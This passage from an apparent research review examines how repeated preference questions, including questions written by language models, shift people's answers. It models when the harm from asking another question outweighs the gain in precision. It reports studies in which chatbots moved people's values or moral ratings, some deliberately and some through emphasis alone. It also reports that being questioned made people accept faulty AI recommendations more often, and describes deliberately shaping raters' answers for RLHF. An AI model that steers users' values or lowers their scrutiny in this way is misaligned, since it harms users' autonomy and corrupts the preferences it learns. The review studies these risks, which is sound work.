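The number seven also understates how many questions people had answered. The 1,308 people had made the 12 other choices about money before they started DEEP Time, so its seventh question was at least their nineteenth of that general kind. If they began to adapt during those 12 choices, the count should have started earlier. Otherwise, people can answer more than seven questions before adaptation matters, provided that the format changes partway through.

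### Why market researchers often ask twenty

Anna's series of jobs is a small conjoint study. Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between versions of it. They have asked for decades how many choices a person can make before the answers get worse.

Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask In Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial studies in which people made 8 to 20 choices among products ranging from drinks to aeroplanes. They split the people in each study into random halves, estimated the average value of each feature from each half, and compared the two sets of values. In the larger studies, the squared correlation between the two sets was 0.72 for the first five choices and 0.74 for the next five. Doubling the number of choices per person reduced the error by about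 30%, roughly as much as doubling the number of people. Johnson and Orme, who worked for a company that sells conjoint software, concluded that researchers can usually ask at least 20 questions without losing quality.

This need not contradict the peak at seven, because the two results measure different things. If everyone adapts in the same way, the random halves will still agree, and may agree better than before. Johnson and Orme could not check whether the later answers predicted separate choices, because most of the studies didn't include any.

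Johnson and Orme did find that people's priorities changed. On the first choice, brand was 1.9 times as important as price, but by the tenth the two were about equal. Anna might similarly start with a preference for a famous employer and end up comparing salaries. Johnson and Orme left open which set of answers is correct. They suggest that the first answer may be best for impulse purchases, while later answers seem closer to how people make expensive purchases that they think about for longer.

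The shift between the first and second halves of the series was about 25% when people had not just completed another conjoint exercise, but only 5–10% when they had. Some of what people learn in one series apparently carries over to the next. An assistant that questioned Anna about flats in the morning should not assume that she will respond like a newcomer when it asks about jobs in the afternoon.

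Researchers worried about long surveys have more often blamed fatigue. If people get tired or bored, their answers should become more random, while practice should make them less so. To separate changes in random error from changes in priorities, researchers multiply the whole utility by a scale factor, α, for each position in the series:

utility of an option at question *t* = α_*t* × (weighted sum of its features) + random error

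When α falls, the choice depends less on the features and more on chance. Tripling α has the same effect as tripling both of Anna's weights in the earlier example.

A 1994 study by Bradley and Daly found that the scale factor fell over a series of up to 16 choices, and this finding became the standard argument for short surveys. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) revisited the question with several data sets from surveys of up to 16 choices. These surveys had presented the questions in random order so that difficult ones would not fall at the same point for everyone. The paper found no general decline in the scale factor, but the relative importance of the features varied between questions by more than a change of scale could explain.

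The earlier studies reviewed by Hess and colleagues show no consistent point at which answers stop becoming more reliable. Two studies found that answers became less random for the first six or nine choices and more random afterwards. Another found that learning outweighed fatigue for the first ten of 16 choices. In a fourth, the sixteenth answer was the most reliable.

Averages may hide people who respond to a long series of questions in opposite ways. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) studied choices about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake and its surroundings. They estimated what proportion of people followed each of several patterns across the early, middle and late phases of the series. About two-thirds kept the same priorities and the same level of random error throughout. Most of the rest seemed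 to learn at first and tire later. These proportions depend on which patterns the researchers allowed for, but they suggest that a single limit for everybody would stop many people too early.

Campbell and colleagues also distinguish between learning how the questions work and learning what one wants. A changed answer alone doesn't show which kind of learning occurred. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover stable preferences through practice. If so, Anna's first few answers might be her least trustworthy. This is compatible with adaptation, since she could first work out what matters to her and then start taking shortcuts.

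Studies of longer series have not found a clear point at which answers break down either. Political scientists asked 4,921 people to choose between 30 pairs of invented presidential candidates. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. These people were experienced survey takers, and party is easy to judge, so answers about an unfamiliar trade-off might be less stable. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) summarises three studies with 32 choices each, in which fatigue appeared but had limited practical consequences.

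According to *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, one of the most robust findings about repeated choices is that people use less information while becoming faster and more accurate. Anna may skip the job titles by question ten because she has learned that they don't matter to her. Skipping them is a problem only if they would matter to her when choosing a real job.

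### Why seven is not a general limit

The best number of questions depends on how much the learner gains from each answer. DEEP Time estimates only two numbers and selects questions to learn them quickly, so most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. A slower method might still be learning a lot at question 15, and its gains could outweigh the same amount of adaptation. A later section gives a formula for this trade-off.

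The number of questions needed also depends on how much data the learner already has about other people. With six features at four levels each, describing one person's taste in computers takes 18 numbers, which six answers can't determine. The model could make good predictions after six questions only because it filled the gaps with other participants' choices. A company with many users could do the same for Anna, but an assistant with no data about other people would probably need to ask her more questions.

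How the answers will be used matters just as much. Li and colleagues point out that adaptation may improve predictions of routine choices. A shopper who starts by weighing price against quality may eventually settle on a rule, such as buying organic food whenever it costs less than 50% more. The later answers in a long series might predict that shopper's choices best, although nobody seems to have tested this. If the assistant has to sort through hundreds of advertisements as Anna would, her rule of being home by six could be what it needs to learn. If she is choosing between two final offers, she will probably consider each one as a whole, so her early answers may be a better guide.

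Accuracy probably declined more because people changed how they decided than because they changed what they wanted. The best evidence comes from the group that chose among six computers after the series. Predictions of that choice were best when they used only the first six answers. If the 20 questions had changed these people's attitudes, the last choice should have reflected the new attitudes, and adding later answers should have improved the predictions. Perhaps people went back to a more careful way of deciding because the last choice looked different and was far more likely to determine which computer the winner received. The group was small, and the partial recovery by question 20 makes the result harder to interpret, but a lasting change in attitudes doesn't explain it well.

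If Anna's rule is only a shortcut for getting through the questions, she will drop it when a real offer arrives, and the assistant can correct its estimate by ignoring her later answers. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers test how well the first five, six or seven answers predict behaviour, and discard the rest if they make the predictions worse. But if the questions have changed Anna's attitude, ignoring her later answers would leave the assistant with an outdated estimate.

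## What happens when a language model asks the questions

Researchers wrote most of the questions described so far in advance, or had a program choose them from a fixed set. A language model can write a new question after every answer, worded to suit the person answering. Human interviewers do this too, but more slowly. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared written interviews led by a model with ones led by human interviewers. Both typically took about 28 minutes, but the model asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers 14. The model took about 3 seconds to produce a follow-up, compared with 39 for the human interviewers. Seven of the twenty model-led interviews reached 44 questions, the most the researchers' guide allowed. Without such a cap, a model could keep asking as long as the person kept answering.

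The follow-ups can also be more personal than a survey question. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model read each participant's ten answers, then wrote three to five questions about whatever was unclear, inconsistent or emotional, quoting the participant's words. If Anna has said she hates missing bedtimes, quoting her reminds her of the remark and suggests that it matters. In the group discussions described earlier, people's opinions seemed to become more extreme when a listener repeated their arguments back to them, and a model that quotes its user does something similar.

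A model also chooses which considerations to bring up. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that AI-led interviews drew out considerations and arguments that a thorough standard survey had missed. This is useful for finding out what Anna thinks, but she might never have weighed some of those considerations if nobody had asked.

### No visible shift after five minutes with GPT-4

An early test of whether a language model's questions change people's judgements found no effect. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 spend five minutes learning each participant's views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people answered yes-or-no questions, some answered open questions, and some judged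 examples that the model made up. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. For each case, the share of people who said yes was similar whether they had talked to the model or written a paragraph.

In most comparisons, GPT-4 predicted people's judgements better after questioning them than after reading the paragraph they had written, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People's unprompted descriptions of what they want can also be wrong, so an agent that asks fewer questions risks relying on a mistaken description.

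The lack of a shift is only weak evidence that the questions were harmless. The comparison group had also put its preferences into words, so the comparison could not reveal any effect that writing and answering share. Each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 people. Even with the three questioned groups combined, the shares saying yes to a single case could easily differ by 20 points by chance. A shift in the same direction across many cases would have been easier to detect.

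Comparing groups would not have revealed shifts in opposite directions, because they cancel out. If 15 people in 100 changed their minds and decided that stealing bread from a large company was wrong, and 15 others came to see it as acceptable, the share who found it acceptable would stay the same, but an agent that had learned their original views would be wrong about all 30.

A model's questions might make some people more lenient in general and others stricter. On a numbered scale, comparing the spread of the answers can reveal such shifts, but this doesn't work for a single yes-or-no question, because the spread depends only on how many people say yes. Researchers could instead count how many cases each person finds acceptable. If the shifts occurred, these totals would vary more among people who had answered the model's questions than among people who hadn't. Surveying each person before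 and after the model's questions would be more direct, but the first survey might change the later answers.

### Values after a neutral conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did measure the same people several times. Each of 200 American adults read three dilemmas that strangers had posted online and wrote advice about each one. The dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, which resembles Anna's, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now.

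After writing each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one resembled them. The descriptions were different each time, so nobody could repeat a remembered answer. For the second dilemma only, 150 randomly chosen participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

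The researchers sorted the values into four groups and calculated how far each person put personal concerns ahead of social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Openness to change covers independence and new experiences, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers care for others. Each term is the person's average rating for that group minus their average for all 19 descriptions, so people who rate everything highly don't distort the result. A score of zero means personal and social concerns carry equal weight.

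All the groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, scores had risen by 0.43 points more among people who talked with ChatGPT than among people who read the text. The difference was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings for caring about others hardly fell.

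By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. About two-thirds of this shrinkage came from people returning towards their earlier values, and the rest came from the comparison group, which drifted towards personal concerns across all three rounds without talking to anyone. That drift may be chance, or repeatedly answering questions about values may have had a small effect of its own.

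In the third round, but not before, people who had talked with a model varied less than the comparison group in how strongly they favoured some values over others, although they did not rank the values more alike. An average can therefore return to its starting point even though people's answers have changed in another way.

The experiment can't show how much the questions contributed, because the conversations included much else. Each began with a scripted message from the participant asking what to consider, so the model first gave its own view, typically in 90 to 190 words. People who talked with a model also spent about four minutes longer on the task. Their advice was more similar to their own conversation than to another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so they had evidently absorbed some of what they read. To isolate the effect of the questions, researchers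 would need one group that received only questions and another that spent the same time thinking alone.

Even a temporary shift could matter to Anna. If the assistant measures her values straight after a conversation, it may record a passing emphasis on her career. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or again after a delay. That would not protect her if she accepted an offer during those ten minutes, because the job would last much longer than the shift. She might not be able to detect the shift from her opinion of the assistant either, since people's ratings of the model did not significantly predict how far their values moved.

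Rahman and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in Hong Kong by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In that experiment, 53 people rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and then had five-minute chats with a chatbot. When the researchers had told the chatbot to change people's ratings, the ratings moved in the intended direction and were still shifted two weeks later. The average rating did not change after neutral chats. But those chats were about unrelated subjects, such as whether people preferred cats or dogs, so they are little evidence that neutral questions about the acts themselves would have no effect.

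An assistant can influence people through emphasis alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans gave their view on defence spending, exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and gave their view again. All three chatbots supplied the same facts, but one emphasised reasons to cut spending, another reasons to raise it, and the third was neutral. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, people in the other two groups moved, on average, towards the position their chatbot favoured.

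A third of conservatives moved away from the position of the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals moved away from that of the one that favoured increases. The researchers had recruited 514 people but left out 178, including those who stopped before the sixth exchange. If people who disliked a chatbot's emphasis were more likely to stop, the remaining sample would exaggerate its influence. Still, the result suggests that an assistant could influence Anna without recommending anything or saying anything false, perhaps just by asking five questions about her career and one about her family.

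### Accepting an answer without checking it

Questions can also affect how people treat the advice that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock, with three fixed requirements per task. An AI assistant answered half of them immediately. It first asked the other half two short questions about their preferences, then followed those preferences in its answer.

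Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would recommend a lock they could install themselves, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
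| Average time spent evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions felt the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check its work, but they did not report significantly more trust in it. Zheng and colleagues think answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled.

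Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant had to guess the preferences of people it had not questioned, and its answers suited them less well. They asked for a change because of a personal preference in 19% of tasks, compared with 11% among people who had answered questions. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting a more suitable answer, but a better fit doesn't justify accepting a lock that arrives a week late.

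People's ability to tell good answers from faulty ones hardly changed. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and faulty answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 points with them. People who had answered questions were more willing to accept any answer. The faulty answers contained the same kinds of fault in both groups, but their acceptance rate was 13 points higher after two questions. An assistant that judges its advice by how often people accept it would mistakenly record this as an improvement.

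People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted a faulty answer from it more often when the fault was in a part of the task that the questions had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They also pointed out the fault less often (23% compared with 37%).

Anna's acceptance could mislead her assistant in the same way. Suppose she has ruled out working on Saturdays. The assistant asks two questions about her evenings, then recommends a job that finishes at five but includes some Saturdays. She sees that it suits her evenings and accepts without reading the rest. If the assistant treats her acceptance as evidence of her preferences, it will conclude that she minds Saturday work less than she said. Her attitude hasn't changed, but her response is contaminated because it no longer reflects that attitude. The assistant could avoid this error by asking her about Saturdays before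 revising its estimate of her preferences.

The participants did not have to live with their choices, so they might have checked a real flat more carefully. Everyone in the second group answered exactly two questions per task, so the experiment shows that the effect can appear after very few questions, but not whether ten would have made people even less careful.

### Changing people's answers on purpose

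Some researchers see the influence of questions as an opportunity. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them.

Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. People can judge a route by its partial return, which is the points collected so far, or by its regret, which is how much its moves reduce the best total the vehicle could still achieve.

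These two methods can favour different routes. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. Route A takes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, for a score of −2 so far. Route B takes three moves towards the destination, for a score of −3 so far. Route A ends eight moves from the destination, so its best possible total is 40 points. Route B ends two moves away, so its best possible total is 45. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who judges by points so far chooses route A 73% of the time, while someone who judges by regret chooses route B more than 99% of the time.

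An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will misinterpret the answers. If most people choose route B and the algorithm assumes they judge by points so far, it may infer that they dislike coins. The usual remedy is a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change the answers by displaying each route's partial return or regret, by training people to calculate it, or by rewording the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by points so far, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

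| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people, then used the same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people, then used a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

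The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people. They also tested the "better decision-making" question and one new wording in a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. Neither question had the intended effect to a significant degree, but the new wording significantly shifted answers towards regret, which it was not meant to encourage, so the effect of a rewording can be hard to predict. The statistical tests also seem to treat each comparison as a separate observation, which would make results from nine or ten people look more certain than they are.

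The changes usually helped the algorithm. The five experiments included ten comparisons between what it learned from influenced answers and from ordinary ones. In eight, the influenced answers more often produced a vehicle that played almost perfectly. One comparison gave mixed results, and in the other, training people to judge by the points scored so far made the vehicle play worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend this kind of influence on the grounds that it is meant to change how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. Every algorithm relies on some assumption about how people answer, and every interface influences the answers to some extent, so they think designers should choose that influence deliberately. Even if researchers could describe perfectly how people naturally answer, a different way of answering might be easier to learn from.

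This argument works well for the game because the researchers had set the points, taught them to everyone, and could check whether the algorithm recovered the right values. Nobody can look up the true value of Anna's evenings. Suppose her assistant displays "$7,500 more per year for each evening hour you give up" beside the better-paid job. Her answers might become more consistent and fit the assistant's formula better, but we couldn't tell from them whether she now finds it easier to express the trade-off she always wanted or whether the figure has made her think about her evenings as something to sell.

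The distinction is easier to maintain when an interface only clarifies what the question means. Telling Anna to compare the jobs as if she would keep them for five years removes an ambiguity without suggesting which job is better. The instruction could still influence her, but the designers would at least know which question she was answering. Displaying a price for each hour also suggests how she should decide. To test such a display, a designer could compare the decisions people later make in a different setting with those of people who never saw it. If the display changed only how people expressed themselves, the two groups' decisions should not differ.

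### Whether more questions from a model have more effect

No study seems to have randomly varied how many questions an AI interviewer asks and then measured people's attitudes. *Can AI interview?* and *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) make the closest comparisons. The first compared interviews with very different numbers of questions, but the interviewers differed too. The second compared a short and a long survey that an AI system conducted by telephone. In follow-up calls, people who had completed the short survey described the experience more favourably, but this doesn't show whether either survey changed anyone's attitudes.

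Rahman and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many words people received from a model and how far their attitudes shifted. But they did not randomly assign people to longer or shorter conversations, and most conversations contained about five messages from the participant. Their results therefore can't show whether fifty messages would have a larger or more lasting effect than five.

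Tailored questions make the missing experiment harder to design, because two people who both answer 20 questions will not have answered the same 20. To handle this, researchers could give the model the same instructions for everyone and stop it at a randomly chosen point. They would have to withhold the stopping point from the model, so that it did not save its most important questions for the end or hurry through them at the start. They should measure attitudes immediately afterward and again a week later, since the effect might fade as it did in Rahman and colleagues' study.

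Another group could answer questions that the model wrote for somebody else, with any quotations removed. If those questions changed attitudes as much as the tailored ones did, tailoring would not be the cause, and a limit based on older surveys might also work for a language model. If the tailored questions had a larger effect, Anna's assistant would need a lower limit for questions that build on her words than for questions it asks everybody.

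## How to calculate a limit on the number of questions

No experiment has found how many questions Anna can answer before her attitudes change. But if we knew how much each question changed them, we could calculate when the harm from asking another would outweigh the gain in precision.

### How many answers a learner needs

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve the number of possibilities. Suppose the assistant must learn Anna's complete ranking of ten job offers. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, and halving that number 21 times still leaves more than one, so in the worst case the assistant needs at least 22 answers. For 100 offers, it needs at least 525.

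Few people would answer 525 questions, but the assistant needs far fewer if Anna's preferences have a simple structure. If she cares only about salary and evenings, and weighs them as in the earlier examples, the assistant can work out her ranking of any list of jobs from one number, the salary she would give up for an extra hour at home. Suppose the assistant knows that this number is between $0 and $16,000 a year and wants to narrow it to a $500 range. There are 32 such ranges, so five perfectly consistent answers are enough. The assistant can ask whether the hour is worth more than $8,000, then whether it is worth more than $4,000 or $12,000, depending on her first answer, and keep halving the range in this way.

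Real answers carry less than one bit each because people are inconsistent. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a 27% chance of being wrong when the options are one unit apart. An answer with that error rate carries at most 0.16 bits, so the assistant would need about 31 answers, on average, to be nearly certain of the right range. With a 5% error rate, it would need about seven.

Knowledge about other people can replace some of these answers. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimated the trade-offs a person would make, such as how much they would pay for something, before the person had answered any questions. Across seven data sets, these estimates were about as useful as data from 6 to 40 surveyed people. Most of the benefit came from what the model had learned about the type of choice, and little came from information about the individual. An assistant might estimate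 roughly what working parents will give up for a free evening, but it would still have to ask whether Anna is typical. The model's estimates were also far too confident, which could lead an assistant to stop asking questions too soon.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested how well a system could tailor explanations to a user after asking five questions. The simulated users wanted medical, mathematical and everyday problems explained in different ways, for example with humour or with formal definitions, and each cared about only two to four such features. The system had learned from other users' profiles which preferences tend to go together, so it could ask about five features and guess the rest. Its explanations got 77–87% of the way from a generic answer to one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

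However, using the average user's preferences without asking anything already got 72–82% of the way. The five questions added only four to six percentage points, and choosing them based on earlier answers saved about one question compared with choosing at random. If Anna just wants a maths problem explained, a small risk of influencing her could outweigh this small benefit, and the best number of questions might be zero. Averages are less useful for choosing a job, where a mistake is more serious. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, so the test could not show any harm from asking.

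Some systems calculate when to stop asking questions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 848 people in the United States and Britain to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. After each answer, the system estimated how much each remaining question would help it predict the person's other answers. It stopped when the highest estimated gain fell below a set fraction of the gain estimated for the first question. On average, it stopped after 8.1 of 131 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that the full set would have given. The first question alone gave 43.5% of the improvement, and the first two gave 70.1%.

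The system succeeded partly because it had a good description of how people's values fit together. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions with only 31% of the improvement. The system also did less well on a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, stopping after about a quarter of the 33 questions with 62.5% of the improvement.

The people in these tests had answered the whole survey beforehand, and the system revealed their answers one at a time, so its questions could not have influenced them. A rule for questioning a real person would have to weigh the expected benefit of the next question against the expected change in the person, but Xu and colleagues' rule includes only the benefit.

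Most systems choose whichever question is most useful to ask next. For example, *BED-LLM* (2025) had a language model choose questions about films by the expected information in their answers, which led to better recommendations for 200 simulated users. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead plans for a fixed number of rounds by simulating many possible series of questions and answers. Such a planner could in principle postpone a question that would change how the person answers later ones. But Wang and colleagues assume that every answer comes from one unchanging set of preferences, so their planner doesn't account for this effect. The "construction" in their title refers to building the system's model of the person, not to the person forming preferences.

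### A limit under steady drift

A simple model shows how a limit can arise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an extra hour at home is worth $5,000 a year to Anna, and the assistant asks her to put a figure on it several times, in different ways. Each question raises the value she puts on the hour by an amount *d*. Each answer also contains a random error with standard deviation *s*:

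answer *k* = original attitude + *d*(*k* − 1) + random error

The first answer contains no drift because no question came before it. If the assistant averages *n* answers, the random errors partly cancel out, but the average is too high by *d*(*n* − 1)/2. The expected squared error is therefore:

expected squared error = *s*²/*n* + *d*²(*n* − 1)²/4

The first term falls as the assistant asks more questions, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where:

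*n*²(*n* − 1) = 2*s*²/*d*²

Suppose *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.05, both in thousands of dollars. Anna's answers then typically differ from her attitude by about $1,000, and each question adds $50 to the value of an hour. The right-hand side is 800, so the best whole number of questions is 10. The expected squared error is 0.210 with 5 questions, 0.151 with 10 and 0.276 with 20. The square roots give typical errors of about $460, $390 and $525.

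An assistant that did not account for drift would miss this problem, because after 20 questions the usual formula for the precision of an average would give a margin of error of about $230, less than half the true figure.

Halving the drift to $25 per question raises the best number of questions only from 10 to 15. Doubling the random error has the same effect, because the best number depends only on the ratio of *s* to *d*. The assistant should therefore ask a careless person more questions than a careful one who drifts at the same rate, although its estimate will still be less accurate. With a random error of $2,000 and a drift of $50, the best number is 15, and the typical error after that many questions is about $620.

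The model assumes that the errors in Anna's answers are independent. If she remembers what she said before, she may repeat the same mistake, and averaging can't remove it. Suppose 30% of the variance in her errors comes from a mistake that she repeats in every answer. The best number of questions falls only slightly, to nine, but the expected squared error at that point is 0.418, nearly three times as high as with independent errors.

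The group discussions described earlier give a rough idea of realistic drift. Each time people stated an opinion, it became 0.09 points more extreme in one experiment and 0.29 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 14. We would also need to know how much one person's answers vary at random on that scale. If the standard deviation is one point, the best number of questions is seven for the smaller drift and three for the larger. If it is three points, the best numbers are 13 and six. These figures are not recommendations, because those people were talking to each other rather than answering an assistant, but they show that plausible assumptions can give very different limits.

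### When the learner allows for drift

If the assistant knew that every question added exactly $50, it could subtract the drift from each answer, and every further answer would improve its estimate. There would be no limit, even though Anna's attitude kept changing. In practice, the assistant has to estimate the drift from her answers. It can do this by fitting a straight line through them and using the start of the line as its estimate of her original attitude. The estimate is then right on average, and its variance is:

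*s*²(4*n* − 2) / (*n*(*n* + 1))

With ten answers, the fitted line's error is 0.345, more than twice that of the plain average, because the same answers are used to estimate both the starting point and the drift. With 26 answers, the error falls to 0.145, below the plain average's lowest error, and it keeps falling as more answers are added. An assistant that averages Anna's answers should therefore stop at 10 questions, while one that fits a line needs at least 26 to do better.

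This works only if the drift happens at a constant rate. *PEARL* (2026), which simulates people whose preferences change, leaves out this kind of change on the grounds that real preferences settle after a period of transition. The simulation can't show that this is true, but something similar is plausible for Anna. The first question that makes her picture a bedtime may change her attitude more than the tenth.

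Suppose the first question adds $50 to the value of an hour and each later question adds 10% less than the one before, so that the total never exceeds $500. The table compares the expected squared errors of the two methods when the drift is steady and when it fades this way.

| Questions | Average, steady drift | Fitted line, steady drift | Average, fading drift | Fitted line, fading drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
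| 5 | 0.210 | 0.600 | 0.208 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.345 | 0.130 | 0.346 |
| 20 | 0.276 | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.191 |
| 26 | 0.429 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.157 |
| 50 | 1.521 | 0.078 | 0.180 | 0.124 |

If the drift fades, a plain average works best with 14 questions, which gives an error of 0.122, and asking 20 increases the error only slightly. The fitted line always has a larger error than 0.122, however many questions the assistant asks. A straight line can't fit the rapid early change, so its starting value is too high, and this error grows as more late answers flatten the line.

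The limit therefore depends on the learner's model as well as on the person. Anna, drifting at the same steady rate, would have a limit of 10 questions with one assistant and no fixed limit with another. Choosing the right model is difficult because the assistant can't tell the two kinds of drift apart without asking many questions.

A company with many users could estimate the shape of the drift by randomly varying how many questions each user answers, but this would give only the average across users. If changes in opposite directions cancelled out, the average drift would be zero and the company would have nothing to subtract. Each user's estimate would still be wrong by as much as the formula implies, because the formula squares the drift and so ignores its direction.

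### A formal model of adaptation

Li and colleagues, who measured a peak in accuracy after as few as seven questions, also built a mathematical model of how a peak can arise. In their model, the estimate after *q* questions is the sum of three things:

estimate = preference behind the real choice + √(1 − e^(−*aq*)) × personal shift + random error

The personal shift is how far someone's answers would eventually move if they adapted completely to the questions. It varies between people, with a variance *B*. The number *a* sets how quickly they adapt. The random error starts with a variance *E*, which shrinks in proportion to e^(−*cq*), so *c* sets how quickly the learner learns. Accuracy is the correlation, across people, between the estimates and the behaviour that the researchers want to predict. It peaks at:

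*q** = ln(*cE*/*aB*) / (*c* − *a*)

The formula applies only if the learner learns faster than people adapt (*c* > *a*) and the first questions remove more error than they add (*cE* > *aB*).

If *E* and *B* are equal, *c* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.05, the peak comes at about seven questions. If the learner is slower, with *c* at 0.1, the peak comes at about 14. If *c* is 0.3 but people's answers contain half as much random error, it comes at about four, because the learner has less to gain from further answers. These inputs are invented, so the match between the first result and the measured peak is not evidence for the model.

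If people adapt faster than the learner learns, but the first questions still do more good than harm, every additional question improves accuracy. Most of the adaptation happens during the first few questions, so later ones do little further harm and still reduce the random error. Rapid adaptation may therefore lead to poor predictions, but it isn't necessarily a reason to stop asking questions.

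In Li and colleagues' model, random error shrinks exponentially, whereas in the drift model the error in an average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/*n*. Late answers therefore reduce the error less in Li and colleagues' model, which makes an early peak more likely. They chose exponential curves for convenience, and say their conclusions require only that both adaptation and learning slow down as the series goes on.

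The measure of accuracy also differs. A correlation shows how well the estimates distinguish one person from another, and it doesn't change if everyone's answers shift by the same amount. That might be acceptable for a bank that wants to know which customers are most likely to repay their debts, but it would not be for Anna. If every user's answers overstated the value of an hour at home by $500, the correlation could be perfect, yet the assistant might turn down a job she would have accepted.

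### When preferences change partway through

In the drift model, the assistant asks the same thing each time, so an outdated answer only distorts the average. With active learning, outdated answers also affect which questions the assistant asks next. In the simulations mentioned at the start, Keswani and colleagues examined how much this matters.

They simulated 50 people for each situation. Most of the simulations of changing preferences had people answer without random error, then switch to new weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. The learner's task was to predict how they would decide 1,000 other comparisons. The researchers tried three kinds of change:

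- Some people simplified their decisions and used only one feature, either the one that had mattered most to them or one chosen at random.
- Some did the opposite, starting with one feature and later using all of them.
- Others replaced all their weights with unrelated ones, as someone might after a deep change in their moral views.

Until people changed, both active methods always beat random questions. One method asks about the least predictable pair, and the other, the Bayesian method, is meant to narrow the range of plausible weights.

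Both methods often failed to recover when there were ten features and the change came late. They did better with five features. When people simplified their decisions after ten comparisons, the Bayesian method overtook random questions again within about ten more comparisons, though the other method took longer. Both methods also recovered well when the change was smaller, with people narrowing their attention to four features instead of one.

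A later change leaves the learner with more outdated answers and fewer new ones to correct for them. If Anna's weights change after question 10 of 50, the learner has 10 outdated answers and 40 from which to learn her new weights. If they change after question 30, it has 30 outdated answers and only 20 new ones.

These answers also lead to poor questions. Suppose Anna is perfectly consistent, and her first ten answers have established that an hour at home is worth about $5,000 to her. The assistant now asks only about trade-offs close to that figure, such as $4,900 or $5,100 for an hour, because these used to be the hardest to predict. Then the value she places on an hour doubles to $10,000. She chooses the extra hour every time, and each answer shows only that the hour is worth more than about $5,000. The assistant may treat the first few answers as mistakes, since they contradict what it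 has learned. Random questions would include some at $9,000 or $11,000, which would reveal the new value sooner.

Random error in a person's answers makes this less of a problem. With the weights used in the earlier examples, Anna would at first have been equally likely to choose two extra hours or $10,000. After the value of an hour doubled, she would choose the hours 73% of the time. Each answer would still give nearly 80% as much information about the value of an hour as an answer to the best possible question. Active learning based on outdated answers therefore does the most harm with people who answer very consistently, and these people will seem the easiest to learn about.

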